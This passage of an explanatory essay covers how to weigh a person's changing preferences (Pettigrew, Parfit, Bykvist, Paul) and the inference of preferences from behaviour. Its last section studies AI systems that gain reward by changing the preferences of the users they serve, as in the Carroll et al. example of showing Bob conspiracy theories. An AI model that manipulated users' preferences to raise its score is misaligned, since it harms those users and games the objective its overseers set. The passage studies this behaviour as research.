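The weights can change too. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers not to have children and is glad to have that preference. If she became a parent, she would prefer being one and be equally glad of that preference. Her meta-preferences change with her preferences, so she cannot use them to choose between her two selves. She could consult her preferences about her meta-preferences. For example, a man might wish he preferred Handel to television talent shows but dislike himself for the snobbery of that wish. But these third-level preferences may change as well, and few people have any preferences beyond them.

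Most American smokers have told survey researchers for years that they would like to quit, but few studies seem to have followed the same individuals' meta-preferences over a long time. The order of questions can even affect what people say about their own values, according to a study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig cited in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). So we have little reason to assume that meta-preferences are more stable than the preferences they are about.

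Pettigrew adds that even a steady meta-preference need not override the preference it conflicts with. Someone who believes that it is colder than 15°C but denies that it is colder than 30°C has to change one of these beliefs, but logic does not determine which. Similarly, Giang could end the conflict by becoming more playful or by deciding that there was nothing wrong with being serious.

### One correct or idealised preference

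Another possibility is that changing preferences are changing opinions about a single correct standard. On this view, which Pettigrew calls the One True Utility Solution, the value a person gives to an outcome x is an average over the functions that might be correct, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is:

U(x) = P(u₁ is correct) × u₁(x) + P(u₂ is correct) × u₂(x) + …

Effie, who is 20, is wondering whether to join the army. She thinks an army career is objectively worth either 9 or 1, with equal probability, and civilian life is worth 5 in either case, so she values both at 5 and is indifferent. By 30 she will be 90% sure of one of the two values for an army career, and will value it at 8.2 or 1.8. She will only have become surer of what an army career was worth all along, though to her friends this will look like a strong new preference. She considers both changes equally likely,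 so she expects her later valuation to be 5 on average, the same as her present one, and there is no conflict between her present and future selves.

Fernando's case is harder for this view. He wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. If this is a change of opinion, he can already predict its direction. Pettigrew accepts that someone who believes in one correct standard can handle this. On that view, Fernando should treat his older self's opinion like that of any other well-informed person who disagrees with him, revise his own as far as seems warranted, and act on the result.

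Pettigrew's main objection is that the standard would have to contain too much. This solution requires a fact about whether studying physics is better than playing in a band, and about exactly how much better. Pettigrew finds that very implausible, even though nearly everyone agrees that the destruction of the world would be worse than a scratched finger.

Full-information accounts avoid such facts by relying on what the person herself would want if she knew enough. Richard Brandt (1979) proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear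 fluids.

Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the approach from one person to humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be.

These accounts work well for Lonnie because his basic aim, to feel better, stays the same and only his information is wrong. In preference drift, by definition, the basic aims themselves change. If Alice cares more about her health at 30 and more about enjoying her meals at 50, her two selves could know every fact about food and still disagree. Each would have her own idealised counterpart, so someone would have to decide which Alice to idealise.

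The order in which someone experiences possible lives may also matter. Suppose a young woman's idealised counterpart has to learn what it is like to live in a convent and what it is like to trade shares. If she starts with the convent, she may find the trading floor vulgar, and if she starts with the trading floor, she may find the convent dull. She has had both experiences either way, but she ranks the two lives differently depending on which came first. David Sobel raised a problem of this kind in 1994, and one response is to let the counterpart forget each life before she experiences the next. But she must eventually remember the lives together to compare them, and it is unclear that she could do so without her memory of one affecting her judgement of another.

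Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He wanted the AI to estimate how much the possible results of reflection vary, and to act only where people's wishes converge. This precaution is sensible, but it limits what the idealised function can rank. The function would presumably rank Alice being healthy above her being ill, but it might not rank her options for tonight's dinner.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) argue that behavioural economists treat a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to recover the agent's preferences by removing the errors that the shell introduces. They reject this picture because psychology provides no evidence for such an agent. Suppose a man takes the cake when a cafeteria displays it first, and the fruit when it displays the fruit first. Even with unlimited attention, memory, intelligence and self-control,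 he may feel more like cake when he sees it first, and he would have made no mistake in reasoning for an economist to correct.

This does not rule out correcting ordinary errors, such as miscalculating what a delayed payment is worth. But Infante and colleagues argue that a person who made no such errors may still want different things in different settings, so there may be no single underlying ranking to find.

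### Inferring the function from behaviour

Researchers in machine learning have tried to find the function through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers people's goals from their actions. The simplest programs assume that people do what best serves their own goals, apart from random mistakes. Under that assumption, a man who smokes every day while wishing to quit would look like someone who just wants to smoke. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that time inconsistency makes it hard to find a "true" objective this way.

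Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, included time-inconsistent preferences in their model. Simulated people walk across a small map to find lunch. Each restaurant gives them one payoff on arrival and a second one step later. They discount hyperbolically, multiplying the value of a payoff d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting.

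Suppose k is 1, and a donut gives 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, while a vegetarian cafe gives 4 and then 6. When a walker is six steps from the donut shop and eight from the cafe, the donut is worth 10/7 − 8/8, or about 0.4, and the cafe is worth 4/9 + 6/10, or about 1.0, so she sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, with the cafe two steps further on, the donut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the cafe 4/3 + 6/4, or about 2.8. A naive walker goes in and buys a donut. A sophisticated walker foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

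The program calculates how likely the observed walks are under many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates, degrees of naivety and amounts of random error, then uses Bayes' rule to give each combination a probability. In one test, a walker ended up at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and attributed the cafe visit to random error.

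Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split. Another experiment gives stronger support. In it, 120 people saw evidence that the walker liked the cafe and then judged single walks. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.

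Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such inferences depend on what the researcher assumes about errors. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her behaviour π is then

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's policy π, which specifies what she would do in every situation. For any reward function R, some planner maps R to π, such as one that outputs π for every reward function. The observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows her full policy.

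One can also reverse both parts. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

A woman who pursues her goals competently behaves exactly like one who has the opposite goals and is perfectly incompetent at pursuing them.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, does not help here because adding two minus signs hardly makes an explanation longer. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, in any reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations are also about as short as an explanation can be. In one, the person always takes the largest immediate reward and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she was going to do anyway. This is nearly the same as the empty function that fits any history. They also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the explanation we would find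 reasonable is more complex than these.

We can explain Alice's behaviour in two ways that are both perfectly ordinary:

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants for dinner, all things considered | a salad | a burger |
| Where she goes wrong | in the evening, when she gives too much weight to immediate pleasure | after lunch, when she is full and underestimates how good the burger will be |
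| What she does after lunch | asks the assistant to refuse fast food | asks the assistant to refuse fast food |
| What she does in the evening | asks for a burger | asks for a burger |
| What would serve her | refusing | ordering |

If these were the only explanations, an experiment could distinguish them. The assistant could ask Alice to choose dinner several hours ahead on a day when she has missed lunch. The burger would be too far off for present bias to favour it, and she would no longer be too full to imagine wanting it. Choosing the salad would support the first explanation, and choosing the burger would support the second. But someone who believed that she really wants the salad could reply that hunger had impaired her judgement, and no choice of hers could refute him unless he accepted some limit on what counts as an error.

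Armstrong and Mindermann call such limits normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues make several. Their walkers may discount hyperbolically, hold false beliefs and make random mistakes, but they never try to avoid what they like. Other researchers assume that people are close to rational apart from random mistakes, or first study people on tasks with known goals, so that a program can learn their typical errors and allow for them elsewhere.

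Seeing how a person reasons would also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a very strong hand matches her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is even better. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but an observer could tell them apart by seeing whether she was calculating from the cards or from his behaviour. To do this with a human brain, the observer would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents the opponent.

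People often agree when they infer each other's preferences, because they share many assumptions about what a mistake looks like. So when Evans and colleagues compare their program with human judges, they test whether its assumptions match the judges'. The assumptions could match and the program could still be wrong about what the walker wants. The developers of Alice's assistant would have to decide whether her choices count for more when she makes them calmly and in advance, or when she makes them in the state in which she will eat. That decision determines whether they treat her twenty evenings as a record of lapses or of her tastes. Observing another evening wouldn't show which is right, because it would fit either interpretation.

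## How to weigh present, past and future preferences

If Alice's calm choices and her hungry ones don't reflect a single underlying ranking, whoever chooses for her has to decide which of her preferences count. People face the same problem in their own lives, often because their preferences change over decades. Two examples are useful tests of how to weigh these preferences. The philosopher Richard Hare describes a desire that someone has outgrown. A small boy wants to drive railway engines, but at 18 he has a classics degree and is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature when somebody offers him a job as an engine driver. Pettigrew's 2014 blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* describes a desire that someone foresees and dislikes. A woman with liberal views on immigration expects to drift to the right over the next 20 years, and she can choose now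 what her country's policy will be by then.

### Counting only the present

According to the present-aim theory, which Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a person has most reason to do whatever best fulfils the desires she has now. The theory deals easily with both tests. The graduate should turn down the engines, and the liberal should choose a liberal policy.

Parfit used the theory against people who think that a person should look after her own interests over her whole life. On their view, she may favour herself over other people but may not favour the present over other times. Parfit asked why they allow the first kind of partiality but not the second. If something can be a reason for her without being a reason for everybody, perhaps it can also be a reason for her today without being a reason for her in 20 years.

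Present-aim theory has more trouble with later pleasures. In the same blog post, somebody who loves Disney water parks can pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list for the best one yet, but paying would be silly because she knows she will have gone off water parks by then. A present-aim theorist can reply that her desire is conditional on its own persistence, since she wants to visit the park only if she will still want to then. Many desires are not conditional in this way. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) gives the example of wanting to be honest and healthy in future, even if one has become dishonest and lazy by then.

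The reply works only for people who happen to have suitable desires now. On the simplest version of the theory, a 25-year-old who does not care what happens to her at 70 has no reason to save for a pension. Parfit preferred a version that allows us to criticise some desires as irrational, but then someone has to show that her indifference is irrational.

### Counting every time equally

Henry Sidgwick held in the nineteenth century that when a good occurs should not in itself affect how much a person cares about it. The idea already appears in Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates compares nearby pleasures to nearby objects, which look bigger than they are. Pettigrew explains the charge that favouring one time over another is irrational by comparing it to paying extra for the £10 note in someone's right hand when there is another in the left, which would be odd.

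Thomas Nagel made a similar argument about reasons in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Suppose a woman will live in Rome next year and will then have a reason to speak Italian. She has a reason to start lessons now, even if she feels no interest in the language yet. If she denied this, she would be failing to treat the present as just one of many equally real moments in her life.

That seems right for Italian lessons and for pleasure and pain, but it is much less convincing for the liberal. If she will hold her present views for another five years and illiberal ones for 30, with equal conviction, then counting all times equally means she should choose a policy she thinks unjust. Nagel saw this difficulty and described a man who values spontaneity and risk but expects to care about status and security in 20 years. If the man regards these as mere tastes, he ought to make some provision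 now for the later ones. But Nagel allowed that if the man is convinced the later values are worthless, he may refuse to give them any weight now.

Past desires are a further problem for giving every time equal weight. When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on its lasting. If every time counts equally, he still had a reason to write poems long after he had lost interest in writing them. A defender of equal weight could say that the old desire no longer counted because he had changed his mind. But if rejecting a desire is enough to cancel it, the liberal can cancel the desire she foresees by rejecting it now. The defender could add that frustrating a past desire, unlike a future one, will disappoint nobody. This is a fair point, but because it is about feelings, it supports Sidgwick, who thought that only pleasure was good in itself, more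 than it supports equal weight for preferences.

### Whether past preferences count

Some philosophers give weight to past preferences. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) describes the most prudent life as the one that best coordinates and satisfies past, present and future desires. Dale Dorsey argued in 2018 that a person can still benefit her past selves. Richard Brandt, however, thought it strange to decide what to do for oneself based partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

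Brandt credited Parfit and James Griffin with a counterexample to the view that past values count for nothing. In Pettigrew's version, Bill has been an atheist all his life and has prided himself on facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. On this view he should send for one, which many people find hard to accept. Brandt replied that we can ignore Bill's new desire because it is not "ideal". But if we ignore his past values as well, he has no values left to decide by.

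Pettigrew thinks Bill's values have probably not changed at all, and that terror is keeping him from acting on them. He compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after several days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. On the way home, she has a car accident and asks for a priest. Hardly anyone would object to calling one, although her past values are just as clear as Bill's. So our hesitation about Bill seems to come from doubt about his present values, and the case does little to show that past values count.

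His own argument relies on gratitude. Roshni's grandmother did hard manual work to pay for the education of Roshni's mother, and later gave up her own interests to teach Roshni. She has died, and Roshni knows that she hoped Roshni would go to university. If Roshni is almost evenly torn, it seems reasonable for her to let this hope settle the matter. Pettigrew argues that she even has some obligation to count it, as long as the benefit she received was just and her grandmother did not act in the expectation of a return. (Without the last condition, people could buy moral claims over others by doing them favours.)

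A person's earlier selves may have made sacrifices too. For years Blandine wanted to be a musician, and she stayed at home practising and studying while her friends went out. Two weeks ago she lost all interest in music and decided to study particle physics. She has a place to do so because of those evenings at home. According to Pettigrew, she therefore owes it to her earlier selves to give their preferences some weight when friends ask her to join a band. The boy who wanted to drive engines presumably gave up nothing for the classicist, so this argument gives the classicist no reason to weigh the boy's preferences.

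It's doubtful that Blandine fits the argument. She studied because she did not expect to earn much from music and wanted other skills to live on. That looks more like an investment in her life as a musician than a gift to her later selves. Another objection is that the grandmother died with her values intact, while Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew answers that the earlier Blandines never abandoned anything, since each stopped existing while she still loved music. This will not persuade anyone who thinks there has only ever been one Blandine, who changed her mind.

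### The Aggregate Utility Solution

Pettigrew treats a person as a collective made up of her selves at different times. Her present self decides for all of them and will soon hand this power on to the next. For each outcome, the present self lists the selves who would exist in it, works out how much each of them would value it, and takes a weighted average:

U(outcome) = α₁u₁(outcome) + α₂u₂(outcome) + …

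The weights α lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If she does not know which outcome an option will lead to, she multiplies each outcome's value by the probability she now gives it. She does not need to average probabilities across her selves, because her present beliefs should already reflect what her earlier selves knew. Her other selves could complain if she consulted only her present values, but not if she uses the best information she has.

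Pettigrew wrote about this partly because he had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child. A woman in a similar position might expect parenthood to change what she values.

| | Utility for her present self | Utility for her later self |
|---|---|---|
| Having a child | 2 | 10 |
| Remaining childless | 8 | 8 |

Let w be the weight of the later self, so that the present self has 1 − w. Remaining childless is worth 8 whatever the weights. Having a child is worth

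2(1 − w) + 10w = 2 + 8w

which is more than 8 only if w is above 0.75. A present-aim theorist sets w at 0 and advises her against it. If she has 50 years left and would have a parent's values for 49 of them, equal weight for every year makes w 0.98, and she should have the child.

Pettigrew argues for a weighted average on the grounds that an aggregate should be no further than necessary from the attitudes it combines. In his example, one friend rates the cinema 3 and darts 6, another rates them 8 and 9, and a third rates them 6 and 3. A joint rating of 6 and 1 would be a bad choice because 6 and 4 is closer to all three friends' ratings. If we measure closeness as ordinary distance on a graph, the ratings with this defect are exactly those that are not weighted averages of the friends' ratings. This gives the woman a reason to use a weighted average, but it does not determine the weights.

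Averaging utilities also has the awkward consequence that the best choice can depend on how much detail the outcomes include. Maura and Noni are considering a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic or a political drama. Maura would rate the biopic at 3 and the drama at −5, Noni would do the reverse, and each is 75% sure that it is the kind she likes. Each therefore expects a utility of 1 from going, compared with 0 from staying home, so they should go. But if we average their utilities for each kind of film, we get −1 for both kinds, so they should stay home. Pettigrew shows that the same thing can happen with one person's selves. In his example, adopting a girl comes out better than not adopting her if the outcomes leave out her character, but worse if they specify whether she is an introvert. He responds that we should always describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything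 that any of the selves cares about. This settles which answer to use, but few people could describe their next 50 years in that much detail.

### Which weights to use

Pettigrew finds almost no rational limits on how much weight a person gives to past, present and future preferences. He suggests giving more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present self, an idea he takes from Parfit. For example, a woman usually shares more memories, beliefs and values with herself next year than with herself at 80.

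Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance and that following it can be unattractive. She returns to Fernando, who wants to commit part of his pension to charity. In the printed book, he will later prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he gives more weight to the selves closest to his present one, he should bind himself to the charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give extra weight to her later self, whose preference is morally better. Pettigrew's theory permits that weighting, but it also permits nearly any other.

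The tests suggest that the right weights depend on the kind of preference. In *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew divided a person's utility into three parts. Only the self having an experience judges how pleasant it is. The present self and every later self judge the value of things like friendship and a career. Only the present self's view of what is objectively right or wrong counts. So the decision about the water park depends on the later self, and the decision about the immigration policy depends on the present one. If someone has to choose between her dream job and a friendship she will come to treasure, it matters how soon she will treasure it and for how long.

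This matches most people's reactions to the cases better than any single set of weights. However, somebody has to classify each preference, and the selves may disagree about that too. Alice might now see healthy eating as something she owes her family, and in ten years see it as a matter of taste. Her present self would then claim sole authority over what she eats later, and her later self would think that was a mistake.

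### What shifting weights do to plans

Suppose the woman in the table is 30 and is deciding whether to have a child at 35. Her values will not change before then. At 30, her possible life as a parent is still distant, so she gives those later selves a combined weight of 0.6. Having a child scores 6.8, and she plans to remain childless. At 35, those selves are close and their weight has risen to 0.8, so having a child scores 8.4. She drops her plan to remain childless, although the numbers in the table have not changed.

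The aggregate is therefore time-indexed, like the utilities it combines. If the weights follow a known rule, her switch is as predictable as a hyperbolic discounter's, so it may be possible to give a stable description of her even though she has no stable plan. Arif Ahmed points out that people who discount in this way can be exploited. For example, she might pay at 30 to give up an option and pay again at 35 to get it back. Pettigrew accepts this but denies that it makes her irrational.

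She could avoid the reversal by giving her self at each age a weight that never changes. Suppose her selves from 30 to 34 get 0.2 between them, her self at 35 gets 0.1, and the later selves get 0.7. Having a child is then worth 7.6 at both 30 and 35. But this works only if she still counts her earlier selves once they are in the past. If she drops them at 35 and scales up the rest, the later selves get 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, and having a child is worth 9. To keep the weights fixed, she therefore has to count her past preferences, which Brandt found strange.

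The weights also need a justification that none of her selves can supply. If the 30-year-old picks them, the 35-year-old can ask why she should be bound by them, and if the 35-year-old picks them, the 40-year-old can ask the same. Equal weights would at least favour none of her selves, but Pettigrew objects to requiring them because they could alienate her from her own decisions. If 50 yearly selves had equal weight, her current values would make up only 2% of the total.

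An exponential discounter never abandons a plan, but her selves can still disagree. Suppose she starts with weights of 1, ½ and ¼ for three days. To agree with her first self on the second day, she would have to give yesterday twice the weight of today. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that all her selves agree only if she values past consumption more than present consumption, and more the further back it lies. If she is indifferent to past consumption, she will follow the plan but still wish she had saved more earlier. This disagreement never shows in her choices because she can't change what she has already consumed.

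Combining several consistent concerns at equal weights can also cause reversals. Suppose a woman averages two ways of valuing a reward. One ignores delay, and the other halves the value for each day of waiting. She must choose between a reward of 10 tomorrow and one of 13 the day after.

| | Value of the 10 | Value of the 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged today, equal weights | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Judged tomorrow, equal weights | 10 | 9.75 |
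| Judged tomorrow, two thirds on the patient concern | 10 | 10.8 |

She plans to wait, but she will take the 10 if she applies equal weights again tomorrow. She would keep to the plan if the patient concern's weight rose to two thirds, because a day of waiting has halved the other concern's influence. So the weights have to depend on how long ago she made the plan. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) requires today's preferences about tomorrow's actions to match the preferences held tomorrow. "Non-Markovian" here means that the value of her current action depends on the past as well as her present situation.

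### Putting different selves on one scale

The parenthood example assumes that a 10 for the later self is the same amount of utility as a 10 for the present one. We can use gambles to measure utility within a single self. If a woman is indifferent between getting something for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, we place it 60% of the way up her scale. But the numbers at the two ends of the scale are arbitrary, so this method can't show how one self's scale compares with another's.

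The choice of scale can change the result. If the parent's units are worth half as much as we assumed, her 10 becomes a 5, and no weight makes having a child the better option. If her whole scale should start 3 points higher, her 10 becomes a 13, and the required weight falls from 0.75 to about 0.55. This shift matters because the parent exists in only one of the two outcomes, so it raises only that outcome's score. In an ordinary committee, adding 3 to one member's numbers would raise every option's score equally and leave the result unchanged.

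One proposal puts every self on the same scale, with 0 for the worst outcome she can imagine and 1 for the best. Pettigrew rejects it with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse outcomes. Each time, the new worst outcome is set at 0, which raises the value of everything else, including lemon ice cream, even though the ice cream is no better for him than before. John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by empathy. A woman might ask whether she would rather be herself now and lose her job or be the parent whose child has lost one. Such comparisons are hardest to make when values change most.

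The parenthood case raises a problem for another idea, which is to fix the scale using something that both selves value equally. For somebody whose taste in ice cream has stayed the same, this might be chocolate and vanilla. But utilities apply to whole outcomes, and each outcome in the parenthood case includes either a child or no child. When she comes to value family life more, the utility of every outcome with a child rises, whichever flavor she eats.

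Pettigrew's own method compares differences in utility. Suppose that before having a child, the woman's utilities for a good and a bad year at work were 8 apart. As a parent, she judges that the value she places on her family life has risen by the same amount. If her earlier utility for it was 2, it is now 10. Two such comparisons, about different outcomes, are enough to fix the whole scale.

I doubt most people could do this precisely, but it asks less of them than stating how strong their desires are in absolute terms.

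It also depends on memory, and the parent can make the comparison only after the decision. Before deciding, the woman has to guess what she would say as a parent.

### Choices that create the selves who judge them

The woman's future self as a parent will exist only if she has a child, so her choice determines which self will evaluate that choice. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) discusses a person who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she does not, so she will prefer the alternative whatever she does. His later paper has a stranger case, which we can describe in terms of where a woman lives.

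| | Her attitude to city life | Her attitude to country life |
|---|---|---|
| If she lives in the city | 0 | −2 |
| If she lives in the country | 8 | 6 |

Suppose someone prefers the city wherever she lives, which suggests that city life is better for her. But she feels neutral about her life when she lives in the city and glad of it when she lives in the country, which suggests the opposite. Bykvist concludes that we should judge which life is better for her by how she feels about each while leading it, not by her preferences between them. Pettigrew's average follows the same rule, since only the selves who exist in an outcome evaluate it. If the later selves have most of the weight, the average favors the country, where she will always wish she lived in the city.

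The rule also seems to reward people for making themselves easy to please. Suppose a woman gives her dull job a 4, and hypnosis would make her give it a 10. She finds the idea of being hypnotised into contentment repellent, so she now gives that outcome a 1. If w is the weight given to her later self, hypnosis scores 1 + 9w, and the rule favours it over leaving her as she is when w is more than one third.

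Bykvist's partial answer is to count only what a person positively favours. Most people dislike headaches but feel neutral about not having one, so acquiring extra wishes to be free of headaches would not improve their lives. This rules out some wants created only to be satisfied, but not the hypnotised woman's, because she really would love her job.

Giving less weight to selves who differ greatly from the present one would help more. Pettigrew's formula allows the weights to vary between outcomes, so the hypnotised self could get less than a third of the weight. But parenthood can change a person just as much, so the woman might have to discount the self who is a parent too. One could instead exclude selves whom somebody has improperly influenced. Carroll and colleagues note that relying on the judgement of future selves assumes that we trust it, which is questionable if undue influence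 has shaped those selves. But we can't identify undue influence from the selves' own preferences, since the hypnotised woman has no complaint.

All of this treats selves rather like separate people, but they differ in obvious ways. Members of a committee exist whatever it decides, whereas if the woman remains childless, the parent she might have been never exists and suffers no loss. Pettigrew compares selves to a group whose members take turns being the only one who can make decisions. Each person should consider the others when her turn comes, simply because they cannot decide for themselves. That is a good reason to consider the selves who will exist anyway, such as the woman at 60, but a much weaker reason to bring a particular self into existence.

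One can average the preferences of different selves without believing that those selves are separate people, just as one can average a patient's temperature over a week. But the belief matters to the argument that other selves have a claim to be counted. Without it, the case for counting later preferences has to rest on something like Nagel's view that all the times in a life are equally real.

### When the later values are unknown

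So far we have assumed the woman knows that as a parent she would give her life a 10. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often cannot know such things, because we can learn what some experiences are like only by having them. Tasting a durian is a trivial example, and for many people becoming a parent is a momentous one. Parenthood may also change what they value. If the woman cannot know her later self's utility, she seems to have no definite number to average. Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised a related doubt in 2006, arguing that a decision that changes the self leaves no basis for a rational choice because the standard for judging it changes too.

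The usual reply is to treat the unknown utility like any other uncertain fact. In Pettigrew's illustration, 30% of parents give being a parent −12, 60% give it 3, and 10% give it 10. Somebody who knew only this could expect a utility of

0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

If the woman used this figure for her later self, she should remain childless whatever the weights. If the parents most like her were 90% likely to give it 10 and 10% likely to give it 3, the figure would be 9.3, and her later self would need a weight above 0.82 for having a child to be the better choice. So she can still average without knowing her later utility, though not knowing it can greatly change the result.

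Paul objects that someone who decides this way defers to statistics and so fails to make the choice her own. Pettigrew replies that the woman asks parents how they feel because their answers are evidence of how she would feel, whereas someone who settles a moral question by adopting the majority's opinion learns nothing about her own values. That seems right, provided the parents she asks resemble her.

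Sarah Moss raises the difficulty of finding such parents. She argues that a rational decision requires probabilities that amount to knowledge, and that general statistics do not provide them when the stakes are high. Anxious people or adoptive parents, for example, may experience parenthood quite differently from the average parent. Pettigrew agrees that the woman would not be justified in copying the overall figures, but argues that she can estimate how much her anxiety is likely to matter, include her uncertainty about this, and arrive at probabilities she is justified in using. He adds that a doctor faces the same problem if a treatment has cured 98% of trial patients but her own patient may be unusual. So if Moss is right, the problem is not limited to transformative experiences.

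Paul's solution is for the woman to ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like, and to leave aside how enjoyable it would be. She can assess her curiosity in advance. Pettigrew replies that this ignores most of what matters to her, and that she might as well base her decision on the moral or aesthetic value of parenthood alone. The objection is fair for anyone who cares how her life would go as well as what she would learn.

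The reply from testimony still depends on comparing scales. If the woman talks to 40 parents, she can find out how many are glad they had children, but it is much harder to find out whether their gladness would be a 10 or only a 7 on the scale where she gives her childless life an 8. If it is a 7, having a child would not be the better choice, however much weight she gives her later self.

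## What a system does when it can change the preferences it optimises

A woman deciding whether to have a child knows that her choice will affect the preferences by which she later judges it. An AI system that interacts with a person every day is in a similar position, because what it shows him today may change what he wants tomorrow. If it is trained to maximise a score that depends on his preferences, it can raise that score either by satisfying his current preferences or by changing them.

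Researchers first worked on this problem in recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts people see. In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues warned that training can give such programs a hidden incentive to change their users. In 2022 Micah Carroll and three co-authors simulated how recommenders might shift users' preferences and looked for ways to penalise those shifts. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, the source of the Alice example, extends the problem to any system that acts on a person repeatedly.

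### A model in which the person can change

The usual model of a system that learns from rewards is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R assigns a number to what happened. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

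This model has one reward function throughout. The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process of Carroll and colleagues adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers whatever affects how she evaluates things. The transition rule now gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state together:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Because the action aₜ appears in this rule, the system can change how it evaluates things. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, which serves as the time-indexed utility function uₜ. R_θ scores actions at every step, including steps at which the system would be in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober woman can have a firm view about what a bartender should serve her once she is drunk.

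People's preferences also change without any help from a machine, so the model needs a point of comparison. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if her cognitive states develop differently under it:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences her in this sense. The definition covers side effects. If developers rewarded a system only for behaving randomly, and random behaviour happened to change people, that objective would create an influence incentive too. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues used a narrower definition, based on whether the system would gain from controlling the person's preferences directly. The broader definition better suits someone who worries about what happens to the person,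 whatever the reason.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach. The system's designer then has to decide which states' reward functions to use.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is back in his natural state at the next step. The two Bobs score the system's actions as follows:

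| | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system to do nothing at every step, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants conspiracy theories at every step, even if he loses interest in them. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

One natural idea is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. This is the real-time objective:

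R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + …

A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over a long period roughly fits it, since each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. If the system never shows him the theories, it earns 10 at each step, or 10H in total. If it always shows them, it earns −100 from natural Bob at the first step and 100 from influenced Bob at each later one:

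−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and turning him into a conspiracy theorist scores 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and converting him scores 100. Over ten, the scores are 100 and 800. So for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy first does something Bob hates and then gives him what he has come to love.

A defender of this objective could reply that natural Bob's −100 must be too small if he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist permanently, and that perhaps he should multiply it by the number of steps ahead. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. The sum also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth as much as a point from the other.

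Carroll and colleagues give another example in which that assumption alone causes the problem. A person's original self rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0, while her changed self rates them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer being left alone by the same margin. Over three steps, leaving her alone scores 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The real-time objective therefore favours a policy that both selves oppose, only because the changed self's ratings are higher.

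### Keeping to the initial preferences

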